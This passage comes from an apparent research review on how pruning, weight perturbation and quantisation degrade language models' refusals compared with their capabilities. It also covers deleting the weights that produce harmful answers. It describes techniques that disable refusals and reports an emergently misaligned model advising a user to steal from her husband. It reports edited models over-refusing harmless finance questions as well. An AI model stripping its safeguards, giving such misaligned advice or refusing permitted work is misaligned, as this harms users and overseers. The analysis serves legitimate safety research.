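A phrase-matcher counts gibberish as a successful attack and can count an echoed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a refusal. Two common alternatives, Llama Guard and StrongREJECT, are based on the content of the response. Llama Guard labels each response safe or unsafe. StrongREJECT, a public test with its own scoring model, scores each response from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it is, so a response that agrees to help but contains nothing usable scores low.

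Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40, answers 25 in full, agrees to help with 15 but offers nothing useful, and produces gibberish for the other 20. These counts are invented, as are the marks in the last row.

| Judge | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matcher | Everything except refusals | 60% |
| Llama Guard | Full answers, and perhaps some of the empty ones | 25% to 40% |
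| GPT-4o, full compliance only | Full answers | 25% |
| StrongREJECT | Full answers at about 0.9, empty ones at about 0.2 | 0.26 on average |

The gap between 60% and 25% comes entirely from responses that would not help anyone commit a crime. A heavier edit would widen the gap because more of the output would be gibberish.

Peng and colleagues saw a similar basin when they replaced the phrase-matcher with Llama Guard 2. Llama 2 still writes fluently at the walls of its basin, so the two judges should give similar results there. At the far ends of the range, where the model writes only gibberish, a judge that assesses content should record far fewer successful attacks than the phrase-matcher. Peng and colleagues justified the phrase-matcher partly by its close agreement with GPT-4 in an earlier study. That study tested fine-tuned models, which usually write well, so it gives weaker support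 for using the phrase-matcher on models with heavily disturbed weights.

The other case is ESI, which needs a judge to compute the score. Qi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with GPTFuzz, a smaller classifier, and ranked the weights again. Disturbing the top 1% of Llama 3's weights then gave an ASR of 59.3%, compared with 59.1% using Llama Guard 3. The largest gap in any model was 2.7 points, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which of these two classifiers is used. GPT-4o judged the final responses both times, so the comparison doesn't test how much the ASR itself depends on the judge.

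The choice of judge matters more when many responses are neither refusals nor usable answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, models that had lost both their refusals and the weights that support harmful answers often produced degenerate text. StrongREJECT gives such text a low score, so by that measure the deletion worked. A phrase-matcher, which only checks for refusal wording, would have counted each of these responses as a successful attack, and the deletion would have appeared to fail.

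The choice of score also matters when almost every response counts as a success. *CircuitBreak* includes two small Qwen models that answered 20% and 28% of harmful requests before any edit. After the edit, a safety classifier flagged almost all responses, so it separated the models less well than StrongREJECT did.

### Correcting utility for guessing

Wei and colleagues measured utility on six multiple-choice tests, on which a model that knows nothing still earns marks. BoolQ, RTE and WinoGrande offer two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA offer four, so guessing scores 25%. The average is

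(50 + 50 + 50 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 6 = 37.5%

The unedited 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 0.58, only 0.205 above chance. Deleting 2.41% of its weights lowered the score to 0.51, or 0.135 above chance. That drop of 0.07 is about a third of the 0.205 the model could lose before scoring at chance.

| Edit | Plain ASR | Accuracy | Above chance | Share of that lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.205 | 0% |
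| 0.86% of weights deleted | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.205 | 0% |
| 2.10% of weights deleted | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.155 | 24% |
| 2.41% of weights deleted | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.135 | 34% |
| Six directions removed from each matrix | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.205 | 0% |

The figure of one third is approximate. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from 30% to 38%, and the true figure may be higher, because "yes" is the more common answer in BoolQ and a model that always answers yes scores above 50%. The correction also changes how the two kinds of edit compare. Deleting 2.10% of the weights and removing six directions eliminate about the same share of refusals, but the deletion removes a quarter of the measurable ability, while the low-rank edit causes no loss that these tests can detect. Removing the top safety direction without protecting ordinary text left an accuracy of 0.38, barely above chance.

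Multiple-choice tests also miss problems in a model's writing, because the tester only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. A model could keep most of its score and still become incoherent in a long response, which the phrase-matcher would count as a successful attack. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tested utility on these six tasks and many others, and found the largest drop in following instructions, which none of the six measures.

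### How much eighty prompts can show

If a model answers a share p of all harmful requests, the chance that it refuses 80 random ones in a row is (1 − p)⁸⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 3.7%, so a model that refuses all 80 could still have a true ASR of nearly 4%. The corresponding rate is 3.0% for 100 prompts and 0.6% for 520. Higher ASRs are less certain. An ASR of 92 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%, and for 87 out of 100 the interval is about 79% to 92%.

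These figures assume random prompts, but Peng and colleagues used the first 80 in AdvBench and Wei and colleagues used the first 100. Peng and colleagues also ran some of their models on all 520. The first 80 gave the higher ASR in all seven cases with both figures, so the prompts at the start of the list seem slightly harder to refuse than the rest. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 90.0% of the first 80 and 85.2% of the full list. Before any fine-tuning, Vicuna answered 5.0% of the first 80 and 2.5% of the full list.

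The choice of benchmark matters far more. Llama 3 answered 0.38% of AdvBench prompts in Peng and colleagues' test. In Qi and colleagues' test, it answered 15.3% of HarmBench prompts and 30.5% of WildJailbreak prompts, despite a stricter judge. Some of the gap may come from the system prompt, because Peng and colleagues gave Llama 3 the one written for Llama 2.

### The system prompt

Peng and colleagues recomputed VISAGE with no system prompt, with a prompt to play a completely obedient character, and with Llama 2's default prompt, which includes instructions to give safe and honest answers.

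| Model | Own default | None | Obedient character | Llama 2's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 85.32 | 80.68 | 86.56 | 85.32 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | no default | 81.10 | 78.40 | 90.40 |
| Mistral v0.1 (7B) | 74.11 | 20.78 | 52.65 | 85.66 |
| Mistral v0.2 (7B) | 82.04 | 64.90 | 75.54 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna v1.3 (7B) | 82.03 | 56.13 | 77.13 | 80.18 |
| Vicuna v1.5 (7B) | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.61 | 81.62 |

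Removing Mistral v0.1's prompt lowers its VISAGE score from 74 to 21, and with Llama 2's prompt it scores slightly higher than Llama 2 does. Its weights at the centre of the basin are the same in every column, so VISAGE measures a model together with its prompt, and for Mistral v0.1 the prompt accounts for most of the score.

Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's prompt improves safety in every model, but their table shows two exceptions, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3. The prompt also affects how the models rank. Mistral v0.2 scores higher than Vicuna v1.5 with default prompts, but lower when both use the same prompt or none.

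The deletion results have a similar problem, because Wei and colleagues used the system prompt only in their plain test. After they deleted 0.86% of the weights, the ASR was 0.06 in the plain test and 0.97 with the suffix. The suffix probably explains most of that gap, but the missing system prompt may explain some of it. A test with neither the prompt nor the suffix would separate the two effects.

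### What a comparable protocol would fix

The pruning test in *Imprint Reader* (2026) fixes several of these choices in advance. It removes set shares of the rows in a model's matrices, from 0.01% to 0.5%, instead of searching for the smallest share that works. It pools 1,253 harmful prompts from four public lists, so an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 10 points for 100 prompts. Garbled responses have their own category, and 350 harmless prompts are used to check whether the model has started refusing everything. Every model runs without a system prompt and always picks its most probable next token.

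The test still sorts responses by phrase, so it doesn't separate usable harmful answers from empty ones. Adding StrongREJECT or a similar judge would fix that. Running each model with and without a standard system prompt would show how much of its safety depends on that prompt. Researchers would also need to choose their cut-offs on one set of prompts and test on another, and to compare each edit with a random one of the same size in the same matrices. For utility, they could report accuracy above chance alongside results from a test that requires the model to write.

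A better attribution score can lower the estimated fraction of weights that hold safety behaviour in any model. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable if researchers use the same score, remove the same share of weights from each model, and compare how many requests each still refuses.

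## Whether capabilities are as easy to break as safety

To show that safety is more fragile than capability, researchers have to make the same change to a model's weights and compare how much each gets worse. The best-known deletion experiment can't settle this, because Wei and colleagues chose weights that ranked high for refusals and low for ordinary answers. The reverse experiment would delete weights that rank high for arithmetic and low for refusals. If the model then failed at arithmetic but still refused harmful requests, refusals would not be unusually easy to remove.

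The two scores also need a common scale. One option is the share of the original behaviour that remains after the change, once the score expected from guessing is subtracted (25% on a test with four options per question). Suppose a score on such a test falls from 45% to 40% while the refusal rate falls from 100% to 75%. The model has kept three quarters of each behaviour, even though the second drop is five times as large in percentage points.

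### Three subjects and one direction

Peng and colleagues claim that safety stays level and then drops suddenly as the weights move in a random direction, whereas capability peaks at the original model and declines gradually. They conclude that only safety has the basin shape. Their evidence on capability comes from one model, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, moved along one random direction. They tested it on three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy.

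Even these curves fit the claim only loosely. The algebra score has a second peak at α = 0.2, where the random change is a fifth as long as each layer's weights, and the foreign policy score is slightly better at 0.15 than at the centre. These two tests have only 100 questions each, so both bumps could easily be noise. A model that starts near 25%, the score expected from guessing, also has little room to fall.

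### Basins for mathematics and coding

Chen and colleagues found basins for capabilities as well as for safety. They shifted the weights of 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models in random directions and tested each model on MMLU, school mathematics, coding and the safety benchmark AdvBench. All four scores stayed nearly level up to some distance and then collapsed.

In some models, other capabilities were as easy to break as safety, or easier. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower than both. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. Results were similar in three models that also process images. Reading text in an image had the widest basin, and refusing harmful requests and answering harder questions about images had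 narrower ones.

The Qwen model's published coding scores fell slowly at first, then sharply, as the random changes to its weights grew larger. The original model scored 0.88. The score was 0.86 when the change to each weight had a typical size of 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The same curve can therefore look gradual or step-like, depending on the range plotted.

Chen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peng and colleagues to the type of test. They marked models' written answers right or wrong, and they say Peng and colleagues used a likelihood benchmark, which produces smooth curves. That can't be the whole explanation if the earlier curves show ordinary MMLU accuracy, since MMLU answers are also marked right or wrong. The two studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have run both types of test on the same model along the same direction.

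The statistical guarantee covers only refusals. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the lowest plausible underlying success rate based on the number of successes in a random sample (here, 100,000 draws). For the Qwen model on AdvBench, the bound on the share of harmless directions falls from 90% to 65% when the noise doubles. Matching bounds for mathematics and coding would allow a direct comparison with refusals.

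They also prove a limit on how much damage any move can do, including a move in the worst direction. Suppose a model scores p on average when random noise of size σ is added to its weights. After a move of length D, its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The formula holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it protects refusals and arithmetic equally. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, which are their figures for the Qwen model's refusals, a move of length 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 61%, and a move of 0.006 leaves 24%. The smallest fine-tuning run they measured moved the model by 0.071, where the guarantee is practically zero. For comparison, the random noise itself has a length of about 251.

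### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the choice of direction

Chen and colleagues argue that pretraining creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and that later training creates narrower basins near it for safety, mathematics and coding. If they are right, safety would be fragile for the same reason as any other skill a model learns late. But their large-model tests used only finished chat models, so they inferred this from the widths of different basins and didn't measure the same model before and after post-training.

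They have more direct evidence that pretraining widens a basin, from a small language model with 127 million weights. Its ability to predict text became more resistant to noise in the weights as pretraining went on, and adding such noise during pretraining made it more resistant still. At the largest noise level tested, the loss of a normally trained model rose from 3.05 to 7.41, while the loss of the noise-trained model rose only from 3.11 to 3.52. In a longer run, the noise-trained model also forgot less when fine-tuned on Alpaca. Neither model had any safety training, so these results concern only capability.

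Moving a model's weights in a fine-tuning direction can break its safety while leaving its capabilities largely intact. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on harmful AdvBench answers for ten steps, then moved its weights further in the same direction. Refusals collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. The effect was milder with training data in which an assistant secretly inserts security flaws into code. The safety basin was much narrower in that direction than in the direction produced by training on secure code, but the MMLU basin was about equally wide in both.

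These directions came from data that encourages bad behaviour but doesn't discourage correct sums, so the choice of data again partly determines the result. A comparable test for arithmetic would use training on fluent but wrong sums. The search for the worst direction doesn't show whether safety is easier to break than capability either, because the direction it found destroyed every ability at once.

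### One weight that ruins a model

Breaking a language model's general ability can require deleting far fewer weights than breaking its refusal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing.

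Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of that study, explains how they work. A super weight usually sits in an early layer, in the last matrix of the MLP. It produces one enormous entry in the model's internal list of numbers, and that entry persists through the later layers whatever the prompt. The weight holds down the probability of very common words such as "the". Without the weight, those words crowd out all others. Running the model once on any prompt reveals the enormous entry, which makes the weight easy to find. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

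*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the deletion on five models, using the published locations. ARC-Easy, in the table, is a set of four-option school science questions.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (1B) | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo (7B) | 2 | 10 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
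| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 6 | 9 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 1 | 8 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 3 | 7 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, deleting the two largest weights had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues infer that not every model has super weights. But they chose the weights by size alone, which the original work had already found to be a poor way to identify super weights, so those models may have them elsewhere.

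Multiple-choice scores can understate how much capability a model has lost. The larger OLMo model's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold and it could barely produce text, yet it still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice science questions correctly. That score alone would suggest a moderate decline. Peng and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with refusals that the model had to write out, which could make capability look more robust than it is.

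Apple's list includes one super weight for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Wei and colleagues deleted about 160 million weights from the chat version of that model to end most of its refusals. But deleting a super weight wrecks all the model's abilities at once, whereas the safety deletion removes one behaviour and leaves most others working. Super weights therefore show that capability isn't always spread safely over many weights, but not that a single ability, such as recalling facts, can be removed as cleanly as refusal.

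Super weights are an extreme case of a common pattern. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found that in several model families a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence on performance, while most have very little. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in these models. These findings make it less surprising that safety depends on a small fraction of weights.

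### What ordinary compression breaks first

Compression is a fairer test than targeted deletion because the people who compress a model are not trying to remove its refusals. The usual method is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. A 4-bit copy allows sixteen values and takes about a quarter of the original's memory.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with the originals. In ten copies, refusals of AdvBench requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of ordinary text stayed the same, improved or fell by about two points. Six of these ten copies appear below. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights, and Q2_K is a much coarser format.

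| Model and method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B), GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral (7B), GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A second judge model relabelled a large sample of the responses, and all ten cases held up. The weak point is the table's measure of quality, BERTScore, which rates how closely a text resembles a reference text. Rounding a model's weights should not improve its abilities by eight points, so the higher score probably reflects a change in style. A rounded copy could also get worse at mathematics without its BERTScore falling.

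We also can't infer from the ten cases how often safety fails before quality, because Kadadekar defined the category to include only cases where refusals fell while quality held steady. Cases where quality fell while refusals held would have to be counted separately. Across the range of compression levels, BERTScore and refusals rose and fell together in three of the six models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model lost both quality and refusals. These results suggest that refusals can fail well before text quality does, but don't do so reliably.

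Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured capability by the probability each altered copy of a model gave to the original's harmless replies, which is more sensitive than a similarity score. Safety behaviour changed in both directions among the 4-bit copies. A copy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. A copy of a Llama 3.2 model of similar size became more cautious and complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become better at spotting harm. A third model showed no significant change.

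Loss of capability did not predict these effects. The format that most damaged the Qwen 2.5 model's predictions barely changed its harmful continuations. Kaya also replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size. The random errors moved refusal rates by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed their estimated effect. As in the basin experiments, random changes do little on average, but a particular change of the same size can do more.

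Pruning gives some indirect evidence that models lose refusals before capabilities. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that deleting the smallest 10% to 20% of weights severely destabilised safety behaviour, though the effect varied between models. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models could lose the smallest 30% to 50% of their weights before performance collapsed. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

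Safety and general ability seem to have failed together in the vision-language model studied in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*. The model's safety behaviour changed sharply between 30% and 50% pruning, and by 50% much of its output was incoherent. At 50% pruning, it gave genuine refusals 32.5% of the time with 30 supposedly safety-critical components removed, and 32.6% of the time with random components removed.

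A model that refuses less may have lost some excessive caution as well as some safety. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* describes a Qwen model that had layers removed and was then retrained without safety data. It refused 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% in the original model, but it also refused only 6% of harmless prompts, down from 51%.

### Why refusal can look like a step

As the probability of refusing falls gradually, the attack success rate (ASR) jumps suddenly only if most requests switch to compliance after the weights have moved about the same distance. The shape of the ASR curve therefore depends on how much the requests differ. Each request has a ratio between the probability of refusal and the probability of compliance, and the logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds of refusing. The model complies once the log-odds fall below zero.

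In the invented figures below, the average log-odds start at 6 and fall by 2 at each step. The requests are nearly alike in the third column (standard deviation 0.5) and vary widely in the last (standard deviation 3).

| α | Average log-odds of refusal | ASR, similar requests | ASR, varied requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
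| 0.4 | −2 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | −4 | 100% | 91% |

The underlying change is the same in both cases, but only the similar requests produce a basin with steep walls. AdvBench is plausibly a set of similar requests, since they are short, blunt and much like those in safety training. Exam questions vary more in difficulty, so a model should start to get them wrong at different distances, which would produce the gradual decline that Peng and colleagues saw.

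Coding scores can also drop steeply because errors compound across tokens. If a program needs 200 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability 0.999, the program works 82% of the time. At 0.99, it works 13% of the time. Real programs allow some variation, but a small decline in per-token accuracy can still cause a large drop in the score. A refusal depends mostly on its first few tokens, so compounding should contribute little to the steepness of the safety basin's walls.

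The threshold explanation is still possible, although Chen and colleagues doubt it because noise changes the wording of the model's refusals. In their example, they added noise to nine copies of the Qwen model and asked each for a plan to hack a government database. All nine refused, with different explanations, but the refusals they print all open with the same apology and differ only afterwards. A threshold would produce this pattern if it took much more noise to switch the model from refusing to complying than to switch it from one phrasing to another.

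Kaya's results also support the threshold explanation. The original Llama 3.2 model complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so many of them were probably close to the point of switching. When Kaya scaled the rounding errors up and down, behaviour changed almost in proportion. At half the real error, compliance had fallen by 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 at the full error, while the model's predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed. On those prompts, there was no range of small errors in that direction over which refusal stayed constant. A direct test would record the log-odds of refusing AdvBench requests and of answering exam questions correctly as a model moves towards the wall of its basin. If both decline at similar rates, the step comes from the choice of prompts and the scoring, and is not evidence that safety is more fragile than capabilities.

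## Pruning the weights that produce harmful answers

Most of the targeted deletions so far removed weights that a model needs to refuse harmful requests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead deleted weights that a model needs to answer them. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, they removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and the 14- and 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 chat models. For Llama, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The models then became much worse at answering harmful requests, even when the researchers bypassed their refusals.

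### Keeping the sign

The score is SNIP without the absolute value: the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less probable. A positive score means the weight makes the harmful answer less probable. Orgad and colleagues delete only weights with strongly negative scores.

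Keeping the sign also changes what happens when the scores are averaged over many answers. In this invented example, three weights have scores on three harmful answers:

| Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average of absolute values | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| B | +4 | +4 | +4 | 4 | +4 |
| C | −6 | +3 | +3 | 4 | 0 |

The absolute score ranks B and C above A. But deleting B would make all three harmful answers more probable, and deleting C would have no consistent effect. The signed score picks out A, the only weight of the three that supports every answer.

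To get harmful answers for calibration, Orgad and colleagues disabled each model's refusals and recorded its responses to 412 AdvBench requests. They used another 100 requests to choose the cut-offs. The second calibration set was 412 everyday instructions from Alpaca with their standard answers. For this set they kept the absolute value of each weight's influence, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary text is worth protecting whatever the sign of its effect. The protected group was 10 to 18 times as large as the group of candidates for deletion, and they kept any weight that was in both groups.

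### How far harmfulness fell

The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1, on AdvBench requests. In the easier test the researchers bypassed the model's refusals, and in the harder one they also disabled refusals in the weights. Each reduction is the largest they found that lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that aren't multiple choice, by no more than 5 percentage points.

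| Model | Refusals bypassed: before | Reduction | Refusals also disabled: before | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.58 | 92.2% | 0.79 | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.17 | 96.3% | 0.64 | 95.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.21 | 94.0% | 0.66 | 90.8% |

The harder test matters more, because a model that merely refuses more often would do well on the easier one.

The effect was smaller on a different list of requests. With refusals disabled, Llama's average score on 150 requests from HEx-PHI fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after the deletion. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 after the deletion, but the larger one scored 0.46, so it could still produce a good deal of harmful text. Llama was also vulnerable to an attack that uses very long prompts, scoring 0.28 after the deletion, down from 0.46, while both Qwen models stayed below 0.05.

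Many of the low scores come from incoherent responses. Some consist of one letter repeated, and others repeat unfinished warnings. A judge model's rating of the smaller Qwen model's coherence dropped from 0.96 to 0.75 on harmful requests, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 on factual questions. The damage is specific to harmful requests, though the responses often look more like broken text than refusals.

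### Random weights, next-ranked weights and facts

Deleting tens of thousands of weights could disrupt harmful answers no matter which weights were chosen. To check, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matching the original deletion in weight sizes and in the number taken from each matrix. The model's harmfulness and ordinary ability did not change noticeably.

They also left the top-scoring weights in place and deleted the same number ranked just below them. This reduced harmfulness too, but by less, and the gap was widest in the Qwen models and under the strongest attacks. Higher-ranked weights therefore contribute more to harmful answers, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that produce such answers and weights that don't.

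Orgad and colleagues ran a third control to test whether the method could remove any given ability. They scored weights on 1,000 factual questions and tried to delete the models' factual knowledge. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. They conclude that the ability to give harmful answers is unusually separable, but accept that other abilities might be separable too.

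This comparison is somewhat biased against facts, because everyday instructions often call for factual knowledge, so protecting the weights behind ordinary answers probably protects many of the weights behind facts too. A narrower ability, such as writing in one particular language, would be a closer match for harmful answers. Another experiment removed the smaller Qwen model's ability to detect harmful requests, and its score on factual questions held up. But the edited model answered "no" to practically every question about whether a request was harmful, so the deletion may simply have stopped it from saying "yes". Its average on six multiple-choice tests also fell from 66% to 51%.

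### Do all harmful answers share the same weights?

Deleting weights chosen from one type of harmful answer made the models worse at producing other types too. For example, deleting weights chosen from answers about malware also made the models worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues removed requests that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, so the transfer doesn't come from obvious overlap in the examples. The weights selected for two types of harm also overlapped more with each other than with the weights selected for factual questions.

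They interpret this as a single mechanism for harmful content. But the shared weights might support only a common form of compliant answer on sensitive topics, rather than a general concept of harm. The calibration answers all came from models that had stopped refusing, and many probably opened agreeably and then gave numbered steps.

Harmful answers seem to depend on very few weights spread across many layers, whereas refusal depends on a narrow band of layers that an attacker can target. Orgad and colleagues looked for the shortest run of neighbouring layers in which deleting weights had the same effect as deleting them throughout the model. To end refusals with Wei and colleagues' method, they had to prune only 5 of Llama's 32 layers, 6 of the smaller Qwen's 48 and 7 of the larger Qwen's 64. To impair harmful answers, they had to prune 16 layers in Llama, and even half the layers were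 not enough in the Qwen models.

### The cost to ordinary use

On the six multiple-choice tests that Wei and colleagues used, the deletion lowered Llama's average score from 63% to 58% and the smaller Qwen's from 66% to 62%. Guessing would average 37.5%, so Llama lost about a fifth of its above-chance score and Qwen about a seventh. Both models also lost about four points on factual questions.

Over-refusal was a larger problem in Llama. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

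| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Apologised before | Apologised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered anyway. Standard tests of utility contain few questions of this kind and would miss the problem.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that producing harmful text is distinct from understanding it, because the edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The results broadly support this, but only with the models' refusals bypassed, since both models otherwise refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. With refusals bypassed, editing lowered explanation quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the smaller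 Qwen. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

### When training makes harmful answers separable

Alignment training seems to make harmful answers easier to remove by deleting weights. When refusals were bypassed and factual accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 5 points, deleting weights reduced harmfulness by 47.5% in the Llama 3.1 base model and by 92.2% in the chat model. The figures for a Mistral model were 18.3% and 65.5%. But in the Qwen models, deletion worked almost as well in the base models (over 93%) as in the chat models. The Qwen base models already refused 40% to 48% of the harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data included examples of alignment.

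OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, can be studied in more detail because its developers released copies from several stages of training. The table shows how much deletion reduced harmfulness at each stage. The last two columns cover only the chat versions and show the results when factual accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 5 and up to 10 points.

| Copy saved after | Refusals bypassed, 5 points | Refusals also disabled, 5 points | Refusals also disabled, 10 points |
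|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 37.1% | | |
| Midtraining (a later stage of pretraining) | 46.4% | | |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, deleting the weights worked mostly by making the model refuse. It raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and it no longer looked effective once the researchers disabled refusals. From the DPO stage on, deletion worked even with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first adds a mechanism that refuses harmful requests, and then gathers what the model needs for harmful answers into a small set of weights.

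The jump at the DPO stage depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. An earlier version of the paper capped the loss at 10% of each model's original accuracy, which is about 4.4 points for the DPO copy. Under that cap, deletion reduced harmfulness by only 36.6% with refusals disabled, little better than the 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning. The best setting presumably loses between 4.4 and 5 points. Separability in OLMo therefore comes with a loss of about a tenth of the model's factual accuracy, more than in the Qwen chat models.

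It is also unclear whether DPO itself causes the change, because the copies come from a single training run and each later copy has had more training of every kind. The Mistral chat model, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, fits the proposed account, since with refusals disabled, deletion reduced its harmfulness by only 12.2%. But Orgad and colleagues say that identifying the cause would take an experiment that controls the training directly.

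### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated, harmless questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Weight-deletion results on emergent misalignment are among the few that concern a kind of safety other than refusing harmful requests.

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of bad advice, about medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, recorded its answers to another 1,000 prompts and used those answers to score the weights. They then deleted the selected weights from the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They tested it with eight open-ended questions. They counted a response as emergent misalignment if a judge model found it badly misaligned but coherent and it was not about the subject of the fine-tuning.

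Deleting the selected weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while deleting random weights had no effect. For example, when a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband and asked what to do, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage. A version without the selected weights suggested couples therapy. In most cases, deleting weights chosen using one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another.

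The deletion stopped the behaviour from spreading, but the edited models still learned to give the narrow bad advice as well as unedited ones did. This supports Orgad and colleagues' explanation that different kinds of bad advice share weights, so training that strengthens those weights for one subject strengthens them for all.

Deleting the weights behind harmful answers to AdvBench requests instead reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases, and by much less. Complying with harmful requests and giving misaligned answers to harmless questions therefore seem to depend largely on different weights, so a measurement based on refusals could miss the misaligned answers altogether.

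### Fine-tuning restores part of the ability

Fine-tuning the edited models on 30 harmful examples restored some of their ability to give harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues used a judge model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each response would be to someone with bad intentions. Responses from unedited models with the same fine-tuning had a median rating of 9. The edited models' ratings were lower, and many more of their responses scored between 1 and 4.

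Some of these responses had the form of a harmful answer without the content. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the unedited Llama model wrote a full specification, while the edited one gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the responses 0.95 and 0.81, so the scores reflect little of the difference. Thirty examples is a light attack, and someone with the weights could use far more. The experiment doesn't show how much harmful ability the edited model would have after a larger attack.

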